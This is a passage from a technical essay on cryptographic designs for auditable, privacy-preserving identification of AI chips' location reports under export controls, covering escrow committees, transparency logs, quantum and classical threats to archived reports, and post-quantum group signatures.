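A separate party can make collusion harder by guarding the ciphertexts. *Seldom* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2024) describes an anonymity network based on Tor in which a consortium votes on police requests to identify users. The relay where the traffic left the network hands over the encrypted identity only after it receives proof that the consortium has logged and approved the request. For chips, the verifier could keep the archive private and release a report to the key holders on the same condition. This arrangement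 is an extrapolation from the paper, and it would fail if several governments kept their own copies of the reports.

Another option is to have a program hold the key instead of people. *Auditable Credential Anonymity Revocation Based on Privacy-Preserving Smart Contracts* (2019) puts this program on a blockchain, where each opening appears in a public transaction. The program also processes every valid request, whereas a human key holder might refuse one. Openings are guaranteed to be public only as long as nobody extracts the program's secret.

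### Checking afterwards whether a chip was traced

Kohlweiss and Miers (2015), in *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow*, start from the assumption that nobody can be trusted with a key that opens everything. In their accountable tracing signatures, the authority chooses in advance whose signatures it can open, and must later prove to everyone else that it couldn't open theirs. With the toy numbers modulo 23, the scheme would work like this for chips:

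1. The authority has a tracing key, (2, 18), and knows its secret, 6. Everyone also agrees on a blank key, (2, 9), generated so that nobody knows its secret.
2. Each week, the authority gives every chip a disguised copy of one of these keys. To trace a chip, it raises both numbers in (2, 18) to a random power, say 3, and gets (8, 13). For any other chip, it raises both numbers in (2, 9) to a random power, say 4, and gets (16, 6).
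3. The chip encrypts its identity with the key it received and proves in zero knowledge that it did so. It can't tell which kind of key it has.
4. The authority can open reports made with (8, 13), because its secret still fits: 8^6 leaves 13. It can't open reports made with (16, 6).
5. When the week's investigations are over, the authority tells the owner of each untraced chip which power it used. The owner checks that 2^4 leaves 16 and 9^4 leaves 6.

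The authority can't pass off (8, 13) as a blank key. Since 8 is 2^3, it would have to claim the power 3, but 9^3 leaves a remainder of 16, not 13. An authority that traced a chip therefore can't produce the evidence that it didn't, even if it controls every other key in the system.

The difficulty for chips is that the authority has to pick its suspects before they report. If an untraced chip reports "outside", nobody can open that report. Kohlweiss and Miers also outline a retroactive version. Whenever a user renews their key, the authority asks them to decrypt a disguised ciphertext. This is normally an encryption of zero, but for a suspect it contains their share of their old key, which lets the authority open their earlier signatures. The authority still needs to know whom it suspects, and it never obtains the share from a smuggled chip that doesn't renew. The scheme is therefore more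 a substitute for tracing keys than for opening.

Signatures take 11 to 45 kilobytes, which led Kohlweiss and Miers to call the scheme mostly theoretical. Their size is less of a problem for chips that report once an hour. The whole fleet would produce about 10 to 39 terabytes a year, which is affordable. Nobody seems to have measured how long a chip's security processor would take to sign.

### A committee that the authority can't find

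In *PAPR*, the authority has to post its request publicly because it doesn't know who holds the shares. Gentile (2023), in *Expanding Blockchain Horizons through Privacy-Preserving Computation*, explains how a user sets up a committee that nobody else can identify:

1. The user takes the public list of everyone who could serve, and makes a commitment to each person's key.
2. The user shuffles the commitments, disguises them with fresh randomness, and publishes them with a zero-knowledge proof that the list is still complete.
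3. The issuer picks positions in the shuffled list at random. The user therefore can't choose friends, and the issuer can't see whom it has picked.
4. The user splits their identity into shares and encrypts one for each person picked, along with a marker that only that person can recognise. After checking a proof that all this is correct, the issuer signs the user's credential.
5. To identify the user, the authority posts the encrypted shares on a public board. Everyone on the list tries to decrypt the markers, and those who recognise one send their share to the authority.

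The members don't have to do anything until someone posts a request. The design assumes a large pool of candidates, most of them honest.

Even if most candidates in the pool are honest, colluders can hold a majority on some committees. Suppose 20% of the candidates collude, and any three members of a five-member committee can identify a chip. The colluders would then control the committees for about 5.8% of chips, or 5,800 in the running example. They could find these chips by testing their keys on the published markers, and identify them without any request. With 21 members and a threshold of 11, the share falls to about 0.1%, or 100 chips. A bigger committee is much safer, but more people have to respond to each request.

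Nilsson and Kron built a working version in *Publicly Auditable Privacy Revocation in Practice* (2021). They studied how its settings affect users' computing load, the delay before an identification, and how many identifications can be made before they start to fail.

The public request also warns the suspect, who can recognise their own shares on the board. A smuggler could move a whole cluster before inspectors arrived.

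### Why past messages are harder than future ones

In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer sought a guarantee that holds even if the police and the judge are both corrupt. They found it achievable for messages sent after a warrant but probably not for earlier ones.

For future messages, the police first post their warrants on a public ledger in encrypted form. They add whatever information the rules require and a proof that a judge signed each warrant. Before sending a message, a user's device fetches the latest post and encrypts the message twice, once for the recipient and once for the police. The second ciphertext uses a form of secure computation that gives the police

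- the message, if one of the posted warrants covers it
- a zero, if none does.

The sender can't tell which happened. The police can't read anything without a post to the public record, and there is no master key to steal. The general version is very inefficient, but simpler ones are possible if each warrant names particular people.

The sender of a past message may have gone offline long before anyone considers a warrant, so the ciphertext must stay unreadable at first and become readable once a warrant has been published. A master key would allow this, but its holders could also use it secretly, so Green and colleagues use extractable witness encryption. The sender encrypts the message to a statement, and anyone with a witness, meaning evidence that the statement is true, can decrypt it. "Extractable" means that anyone who learns anything about the message must have a witness. Here the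 statement is that a judge has signed a relevant warrant and the required notice appears on the ledger. The witness is the signed warrant together with the ledger's proof of publication.

They also prove that any system with this guarantee, however it is built, would contain witness encryption. To encrypt a secret to the statement "the official procedure has been completed for this message", you could send the secret through the system. Only someone with a record of the completed procedure could read it, which is what witness encryption means. The argument depends on the police and the judge being unable to fake the record by themselves, because if they could, they could also skip publication.

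This result covers only statements about the procedure, so it doesn't require witness encryption for every kind of statement, which cryptographers think is unlikely to exist. But nobody has a practical witness encryption scheme for statements about the procedure either.

Opening a chip report is nearly always retrospective, because the chip reports before anyone knows there is a reason to identify it. A chip scheme therefore can't currently rule out secret openings by mathematics alone. It also depends on the honesty of some of the people or machines that hold the secret.

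### A changing committee that checks the warrant

Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues, in *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance*, accept that limit and try to make collusion as hard as possible. Their example is an anonymous messaging service:

1. Each month, the user and the service operator create a secret together. The operator keeps one half. The user encrypts the other half with a committee's public key and gives the operator the ciphertext.
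2. The user encrypts their identity with the month's secret in every message, and proves in zero knowledge that they did.
3. The police get a judge to sign a warrant that lists the users and months to be covered. The operator gives them its halves of the secrets and the matching ciphertexts.
4. The police post a request on a blockchain. It contains disguised copies of the ciphertexts, a public summary, and the full warrant encrypted for an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a judge signed the warrant and that everything else matches it.
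5. The committee members check the proof and post partial decryptions that only the police can read. They never learn whose secret they are helping to decrypt.
6. The members pass the committee's key, in new shares, to a new committee and erase their own shares.

Each committee member stays anonymous until it sends its only batch of messages, so an attacker doesn't know whom to bribe or hack. Even a majority of the committee can't recover a user's secret without the operator's half. If that majority colludes with the operator, though, they can recover the secret without posting anything. The design also assumes the judge and the auditor are honest. If someone steals the judge's signing key, the court can notice that the blockchain shows more warrants than it signed.

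The committee's work grows with the number of people under surveillance, not the number of users, which would suit a large fleet. However, each ciphertext takes at least 1.5 megabytes, so hourly reports from 100,000 chips would add up to about 1.4 petabytes a year. Most of this size comes from how the example hides and proves the sender's identity. A chip scheme might keep the short group signature and use only the committee from this design, with the opening key as the committee's key, but someone would have to prove this combination secure.

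### What could run today

| Design | What a secret opening would take | Works on past reports | Ready to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log with 3-of-5 key holders | Three dishonest holders | Yes | Yes |
| Accountable tracing signatures | Owners would find out afterwards | Only if the suspect renews its key | As a trial |
| *PAPR* | Enough dishonest members on one chip's committee | Yes | As a trial, with a suitable pool |
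| Access to future messages | No known method | No | Perhaps, with simple warrants |
| Access to past messages | No known method | Yes | No |
| Auditable surveillance | A dishonest committee and operator | Yes | Not as published |

The log with ordinary key holders gives the weakest guarantee of the six, but every part of it is well understood and it can open a report from an unknown chip, so it seems the sensible place to start. Designers could add the changing committee later if methods for choosing its members mature. Bruschi and colleagues warn that in any committee used as a substitute for witness encryption, enough members can decrypt privately and ignore the public conditions.

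### Keeping investigations secret for a while

If the log showed an opening two days after a smuggled chip reported "outside", the smuggler could guess the reason. Wagner and colleagues want the public to see an overview of requests as they happen and the details later, an approach they call "translucency". During the delay, outsiders cannot examine a wrongful opening.

The simplest way to delay publishing the details is a sealed entry. The agency hashes the full request together with a long random number and publishes only the hash. When it later reveals both, anyone can check that they match the hash. Without the random number, an outsider who could guess the rest of the request could identify the report by trying each of the day's 2.4 million until the hash matched.

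The key holders would get the contents and the random number with the request, so each could confirm that the seal matches before responding. If the agency never unsealed the contents, any one of the three holders who took part could publish them at the deadline, which could be the day the owner is due to receive notice.

Even sealed entries reveal when openings happen. To hide the timing, the agency could post ten entries every day and leave most of them blank. With 50 openings a year, 3,600 of the 3,650 entries would be blank, and an observer couldn't tell which. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement for chips.

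Published totals show whether use of the power is growing. Readers currently have to trust the figures that companies publish on secret government requests. Kohlweiss and Miers show how an authority could prove such figures. If all the disguised keys are on a public ledger, the authority can prove in zero knowledge that, for example, fewer than 1% of them are tracing keys under secrecy orders. In Fetzer and colleagues' system, anyone can compute totals from the public summaries, and the auditor can prove further facts, such as that no warrant in a given period named a certain person.

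The total number of openings is weak evidence about whether any particular opening was lawful. Fifty openings in a year could all be lawful, or five of them could be aimed at a competitor. The system therefore needs an auditor who can read the sealed entries, preferably a group of three with a 2-of-3 threshold. The privacy group in *Frontdoors, Not Backdoors* could be one of the three members.

### What a public entry should contain

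In *VeilAudit* (2025), a design for blockchains, a request to identify someone carries a case number and the auditor's evidence, and each committee member reviews it separately before approving or refusing. An entry for a chip opening could record the same things, but in stages:

| When | What becomes public |
|---|---|
| Before the key holders respond | Entry number, time, sealed hash of the request, latest date for unsealing |
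| Every quarter | Requests approved and refused by each court; separate totals for openings, denial proofs, admitters' tokens and tracing keys; number of reports affected |
| When the seal ends | Case number, agency, rule the chip appeared to break, judge's signed order, types of evidence and their error rates, each holder's signed decision, whether the case used the emergency route |
| When the case ends | Whether an inspection confirmed the violation, and any remedy for the owner |
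| Never, unless a court orders it | The report itself, the chip's certificate or serial number, the owner's name, the partial results, the opening proof |

The first stage contains so little because any other detail would distinguish real entries from blank ones.

The partial results and the opening proof must stay private because both reveal the chip's certificate. The sealed part can instead include a hash of the report, and a second entry can add a hash of the opening proof, each made with its own random number. The owner receives the originals and the random numbers with the notice, and can check that they match the log. An owner who receives a notice with no matching entry would know that the opening was not logged, and auditors who find an entry with no notice would know that the agency had failed to inform someone.

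### Catching key holders who bypass the log

Three colluding key holders can ignore all of this, so auditors have to look for signs that someone has used the result of a secret opening. The following methods are extrapolations that nobody seems to have tried on chips.

Colluders need the issuer's register to match a certificate to a chip, so the issuer could log every lookup. Auditors could then flag any lookup without a recorded opening as suspicious. Colluders with their own copy of the register would avoid this check, which is a good reason for the issuer to answer single queries and never share the whole register.

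Auditors could also plant decoys. Suppose 40 chips are really outside the licensed region, and auditors secretly register 20 more that report "outside" and belong to a front company. Colluders who open reports from five of these 60 chips have an 88% chance of hitting at least one decoy. Opening a decoy's report leaves no trace, but visiting the front company or asking about its purchases leaves one. Decoys would work better against officials who want to act on what they learn than against an intelligence service that only watches. They would also waste about a third of the lawful openings.

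Courts can reduce the incentive to collude by rejecting evidence from any opening that isn't in the log. Investigators might then claim that a lead from an unlogged opening came from an informant, so a judge should ask how they first came to suspect the chip.

Cryptographers have also designed threshold encryption with traceable shares. If corrupt holders build a decryption device and sell it, an investigator who obtains it can test it with specially prepared ciphertexts and identify at least one of the shares inside. This deters holders from selling their shares, but not from using them privately.

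If auditors do discover collusion, the honest holders need new partners and a new opening key, though the reports already archived stay exposed.

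## Keeping archived reports anonymous for decades

Anyone who keeps a copy of the reports can also wait for the encryption to fail, and would then need no key holder's help.

A signature has to resist forgery only while people rely on it. If the verifier checked a report in 2026 and put its hash in a transparency log, the report is still credible even if someone learns to forge signatures in 2040, because the hash was logged before forgery was possible. But the encrypted certificate inside the report has to resist attack for as long as the chip's identity matters, and nobody can re-encrypt copies that other people already hold. If a fleet moves to a stronger encryption scheme at the end of 2030 and its owners want 20 years of anonymity, the last reports under the old scheme must withstand every attack found before the end of 2050.

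Most smuggling cases probably need only a few years of anonymity, since the chips will soon be obsolete. But reports showing where a country keeps its computing power and how fast that power grew could interest a rival for much longer.

### What a quantum computer would break

In the 2004 scheme by Boneh and others, the weak part of a report is the encrypted certificate. The opening key that decrypts it consists of two exponents, ξ1 and ξ2, for which u^ξ1 = v^ξ2 = h. Since u, v and h are public, anyone who can compute discrete logarithms, which means finding an exponent from the base and the result, can compute the key.

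In the toy example, the attacker has to find the power of 2 that leaves 18. Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm finds it by looking for a repeating pattern. The value of 2^x · 18^y stays the same when x goes up by 6 and y goes down by 1, because 2^6 leaves 18. A quantum computer can evaluate this formula on a combination of all possible inputs and extract the step at which the values repeat, which reveals the secret exponent, 6.

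Two such calculations, one for ξ1 and one for ξ2, would let an attacker open every report made under the key. The 3-of-5 threshold gives no protection, because the attacker works from the public key and needs no shares. The archive's owner could then learn as much as someone who had stolen the opening key, and could sort the reports by chip.

The zero-knowledge proof doesn't have this weakness, because random masks hide its secrets. Even with unlimited computing power, an attacker could learn nothing from the proof that they couldn't already learn from the encrypted certificate.

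A third calculation, on the public value w = g2^γ, would give the attacker the issuing key, which they could use to admit invented chips. A court in 2045 should therefore trust an old report only if it was logged before the break, and the log's signatures must also resist quantum computers. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) compares two kinds of quantum-resistant signatures. Signatures based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are relatively short and quick to check. Hash-based signatures are longer but rest on more conservative assumptions.

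### The threat in December 2026

Better algorithms have sharply reduced the size of the quantum computer that an attacker would need. Estimates count logical qubits, which are error-corrected units built from many physical qubits, and Toffoli gates, the operations that dominate the running time. These figures are for secp256k1, the 256-bit elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses:

| Estimate | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
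|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 2,330 | 230 billion |
| March 2026 | 1,200 | 90 million |
| Cited in November 2026 | About 1,450 | 40 million |

The first figure comes from *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, and the last from *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026). The March estimate, from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), corresponds to fewer than 500,000 physical qubits running for minutes. The researchers withheld their circuits and instead published a zero-knowledge proof of the circuits' properties, but *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that a comparable open design followed in June.

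BLS12-381, the set of pairing groups assumed so far, works with 381-bit numbers, so breaking it would take a somewhat larger quantum computer. No such machine exists. *Quantum Horizon* puts 2026 hardware at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and the best demonstrations at up to 96 logical qubits.

Attacks using ordinary computers may be a more urgent worry than attacks using quantum computers. On 2 December 2026 the NSA advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency cited recent discoveries by AI companies and warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (text reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics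 behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public, but they didn't say which systems are weak.

Outsiders disagree about what to infer from the NSA's advisory. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is less sure, because the NSA's older guidance already preferred larger curves. The advisory also tells operators to look for pairing-based cryptography. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes that passage and points out that an algorithm can be missing from the NSA's approved list without being insecure. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) notes that no public paper explains the problem, and no outsider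 knows whether it extends to pairings.

The 2^128 steps given earlier for BLS12-381 are therefore only roughly what the best published attack requires. For reports that must stay anonymous for decades, this uncertainty alone is a good reason not to start with a pairing-based scheme.

RSA relies on a different problem, factoring large numbers. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA number on 19 September 2026, 16 days after the previous record. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*), equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs working continuously. Claude adapted existing software to GPUs, so the advance was in engineering and not a new mathematical attack. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2,048-bit number would be about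 35 billion times harder to factor.

The record has little direct bearing on chip reports, because the factoring method doesn't find exponents on elliptic curves. Pairings are a partial exception because they convert the problem into one in a larger number system, where related methods do work, but for BLS12-381 the numbers there are 4,572 bits long. The record matters more as a sign that AI agents can quickly speed up known attacks, which is a reason to leave a wide safety margin.

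Deadlines for ending the use of old schemes do not protect reports already in an archive. The NSA's rules for national security systems set a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. *Is RSA broken?* reports that NIST will deprecate RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the migration of their own systems up to the first half of 2027.

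### Can an openable report stay anonymous for ever?

If every valid report can be opened with any secret key that matches a public key, the reports can't stay anonymous against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The attacker can run the key-generation procedure with every possible choice of random numbers until it produces the same public key, then open the reports with the matching secret key.

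The argument seems to hold even if several secret keys match the public key. In a correct scheme, any key pair from the key-generation procedure will open honest reports properly, and the attacker's pair is one of these. If the scheme allows rare failures, the attacker can choose at random among the matching keys and will fail no more often than the real opener does. Permanent anonymity is therefore incompatible with opening from public data, and better mathematics can only make the attacker's search longer.

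The argument doesn't apply to reports that contain nothing to open. In the toy version of the scheme by Bartusek and others, a chip in the licensed region sends Q = 3 and encrypts its identity with a key S. All 11 possible values of S are equally likely given Q, so no amount of computing can reveal which one the chip used. Only the "outside" reports would eventually lose their anonymity, provided that the zero-knowledge proof also keeps its secrets hidden against unlimited computing.

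Another option is to keep a secret needed to identify the chips outside the archive. For example, each report could carry a random serial number, and the key holders could keep a table matching each number to its chip. At 12 bytes per entry, a year's table for the fleet would take about 10.5 gigabytes. The holders could split it with Shamir's method, which hides a secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Once they erased the table, nobody could identify the chips from the archive.

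This is an extrapolation, and it depends on two conditions. The chip would need a fresh random signing key for every report, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could link keys derived from one seed. Whoever handed out the serial numbers would also have to delete them. Outsiders could no longer be sure that every report can be opened, because they couldn't check that the table was complete.

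A short secret key is a practical compromise. If the issuer encrypts chip numbers with AES, an attacker with unlimited computing power can try every key and recognise the one that always produces valid chip numbers. But the best known general quantum search reduces the work for a 256-bit key from 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still infeasible.

### Post-quantum schemes that exist

Fadavi, Azimi and colleagues (2026), in *DGSP*, use such a secret in a group signature built only from hash functions and symmetric encryption. Applied to chips, it would work like this:

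1. The chip makes a batch of one-time key pairs and sends the public keys to the group manager.
2. The manager encrypts the chip's number with a secret AES key and signs a certificate for each one-time key.
3. The chip signs each report with a new one-time key and attaches the certificate.
4. To open a report, the manager decrypts the chip's number and provides a proof that anyone can check.

Someone who steals a chip's secrets can't use them to identify its earlier reports. The documentation for the *DGSP* code gives signature sizes from 8.5 to 52 kilobytes. On one core of a laptop processor, signing took 1.4 milliseconds, checking a signature took two to three, and opening one took 0.7. Making a certificate took 61 milliseconds in the faster version tested, so two cores could make the 2.4 million certificates the whole fleet needs each day. An older scheme, DGMT, has signatures three to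 five times shorter, but the extended version of *DGSP* notes that it allows only 32,768 members, which is too few for 100,000 chips.

The main drawback for chips is that one manager both issues certificates and opens signatures. If the chip maker were the manager, it could identify the chip behind every report on its own. The five key holders could share the AES key and use it through secure computation, but they would have to do this for every certificate, because the manager needs the key to issue certificates as well as to open signatures. Nobody appears to have tried this. The documentation also doesn't list non-frameability among the scheme's properties.

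Lattice-based schemes, like pairing-based ones, can prove statements about hidden certificates, and their proofs are getting smaller. Jeudy (2026) reports in *Design of Advanced Post-Quantum Signatures* that proofs for an anonymous credential shrank from over 670 megabytes in 2016 to 54 kilobytes in 2025 and 47 kilobytes in 2026. A group signature built the same way would be larger because it also needs an encrypted identity. A 2021 group signature from *Shorter Lattice-Based Group Signatures via “Almost Free” Encryption and Other Optimizations* (Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and colleagues) takes about 200 kilobytes.

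| Scheme | Size per report | Fleet total per year | Has an opener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based scheme of 2004 | 336 bytes | 0.3 terabytes | Yes |
| *DGSP*, smallest version | 8.5 kilobytes | 7 terabytes | Yes |
| *DGSP*, highest security level | 32–52 kilobytes | 28–46 terabytes | Yes |
| Lattice credential proof, 2026 | 47 kilobytes | 41 terabytes | No |
| Lattice group signature, 2021 | 200 kilobytes | 175 terabytes | Yes |

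Even the largest of these would be practical for hourly reports. It is harder to find a scheme that supports the necessary functions. *Lattice Group Signatures, Revisited* (Delhom, Fouque et al., 2026) presents a more efficient design, but only for groups with fixed membership. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2025) gives a lattice version of EPID, which provides anonymous attestation without an opener. A device using EPID must prove that it didn't produce any blacklisted signature, and in earlier post-quantum versions this proof was large or slow to compute. Jeudy and Sanders move most of that work out of the zero-knowledge proof.

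Lattice cryptography has its own risks. In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum attack on the structured lattices behind several NIST standards. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations even against the smallest versions, so it is not a threat today. But CIRG expects the attack to improve and recommends high security levels, systems whose parts are easy to replace, and hybrid schemes.

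### Hybrids can weaken anonymity

A hybrid combines two schemes based on different mathematical problems, so an attacker has to break both. A hybrid that protects against forgery is simple to build. The chip attaches two signatures, and the verifier accepts the report only if both are valid.

The same arrangement would weaken anonymity. If each group signature contained its own encrypted copy of the chip's identity, an attacker could identify the chip by breaking either encryption scheme. The chip should instead encrypt its identity once, under two masks, as in message-dependent opening. It would use ElGamal for the first mask and send the second to the opener under lattice-based encryption, so an attacker who broke only one scheme couldn't identify the chip.

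The chip would also have to prove in zero knowledge that it had applied both masks correctly, and the proof would have to hide the certificate from quantum computers. A proof that combines the two kinds of mathematics is likely to be slow and complicated. A search found no such scheme for chips.

### Measures that need no new mathematics

The key holders can create a new opening key every week. A thief who obtained three shares of one week's key could then open 16.8 million reports, instead of the 876 million from a whole year. Weekly keys protect much less against a quantum computer, because the attacker would need 104 discrete logarithms to open a year's reports instead of two. At ten minutes each, these would take about 17 hours.

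The holders can also erase their shares when the period for investigations ends. At least three of the five must do so, leaving at most two shares. If each holder independently had a 5% chance of secretly keeping a copy, the key would have a 0.12% chance of surviving. Erasure protects old reports from later theft and court orders, but not from someone who breaks the encryption, because the public key still determines the secret key. It also prevents lawful openings of those reports. Refreshing the shares can't replace erasure because it keeps the same key.

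Deleting the reports themselves protects against all these threats. With a 90-day limit, the verifier would hold 216 million reports, compared with 4.4 billion after five years without a limit. Deletion works only if nobody else has copies, and under a treaty several governments might insist on keeping their own. Eavesdroppers could also collect reports, so chips should send them over a connection with post-quantum encryption. Valsorda prioritizes such encryption over replacing signatures.

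If a verifier has to keep reports for longer, it can encrypt the signatures in its archive with AES-256 and give the key to someone else. A thief who took only the archive would then have to break AES before reaching the weaker encryption inside. This would work with existing pairing-based signatures, but it would protect only the verifier's own copy.

Many audits don't need the signatures. To show that 99,999 chips reported in a given hour and that 40 of them were outside the licensed region, the verifier could keep those two numbers, signed by independent witnesses who checked the reports at the time. It would need to store full reports only if they showed signs of a violation. In the earlier example, 960 of the day's 2.4 million reports did, or 0.04%.

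The drawback is that investigators couldn't go back to reports that looked innocent at the time. If an inspector found modified firmware in a chip that had always written "inside", its old reports would be gone. Keeping everything for 90 days and only the suspicious reports after that seems a reasonable compromise for export controls, provided inspections are frequent enough to find such chips within 90 days.
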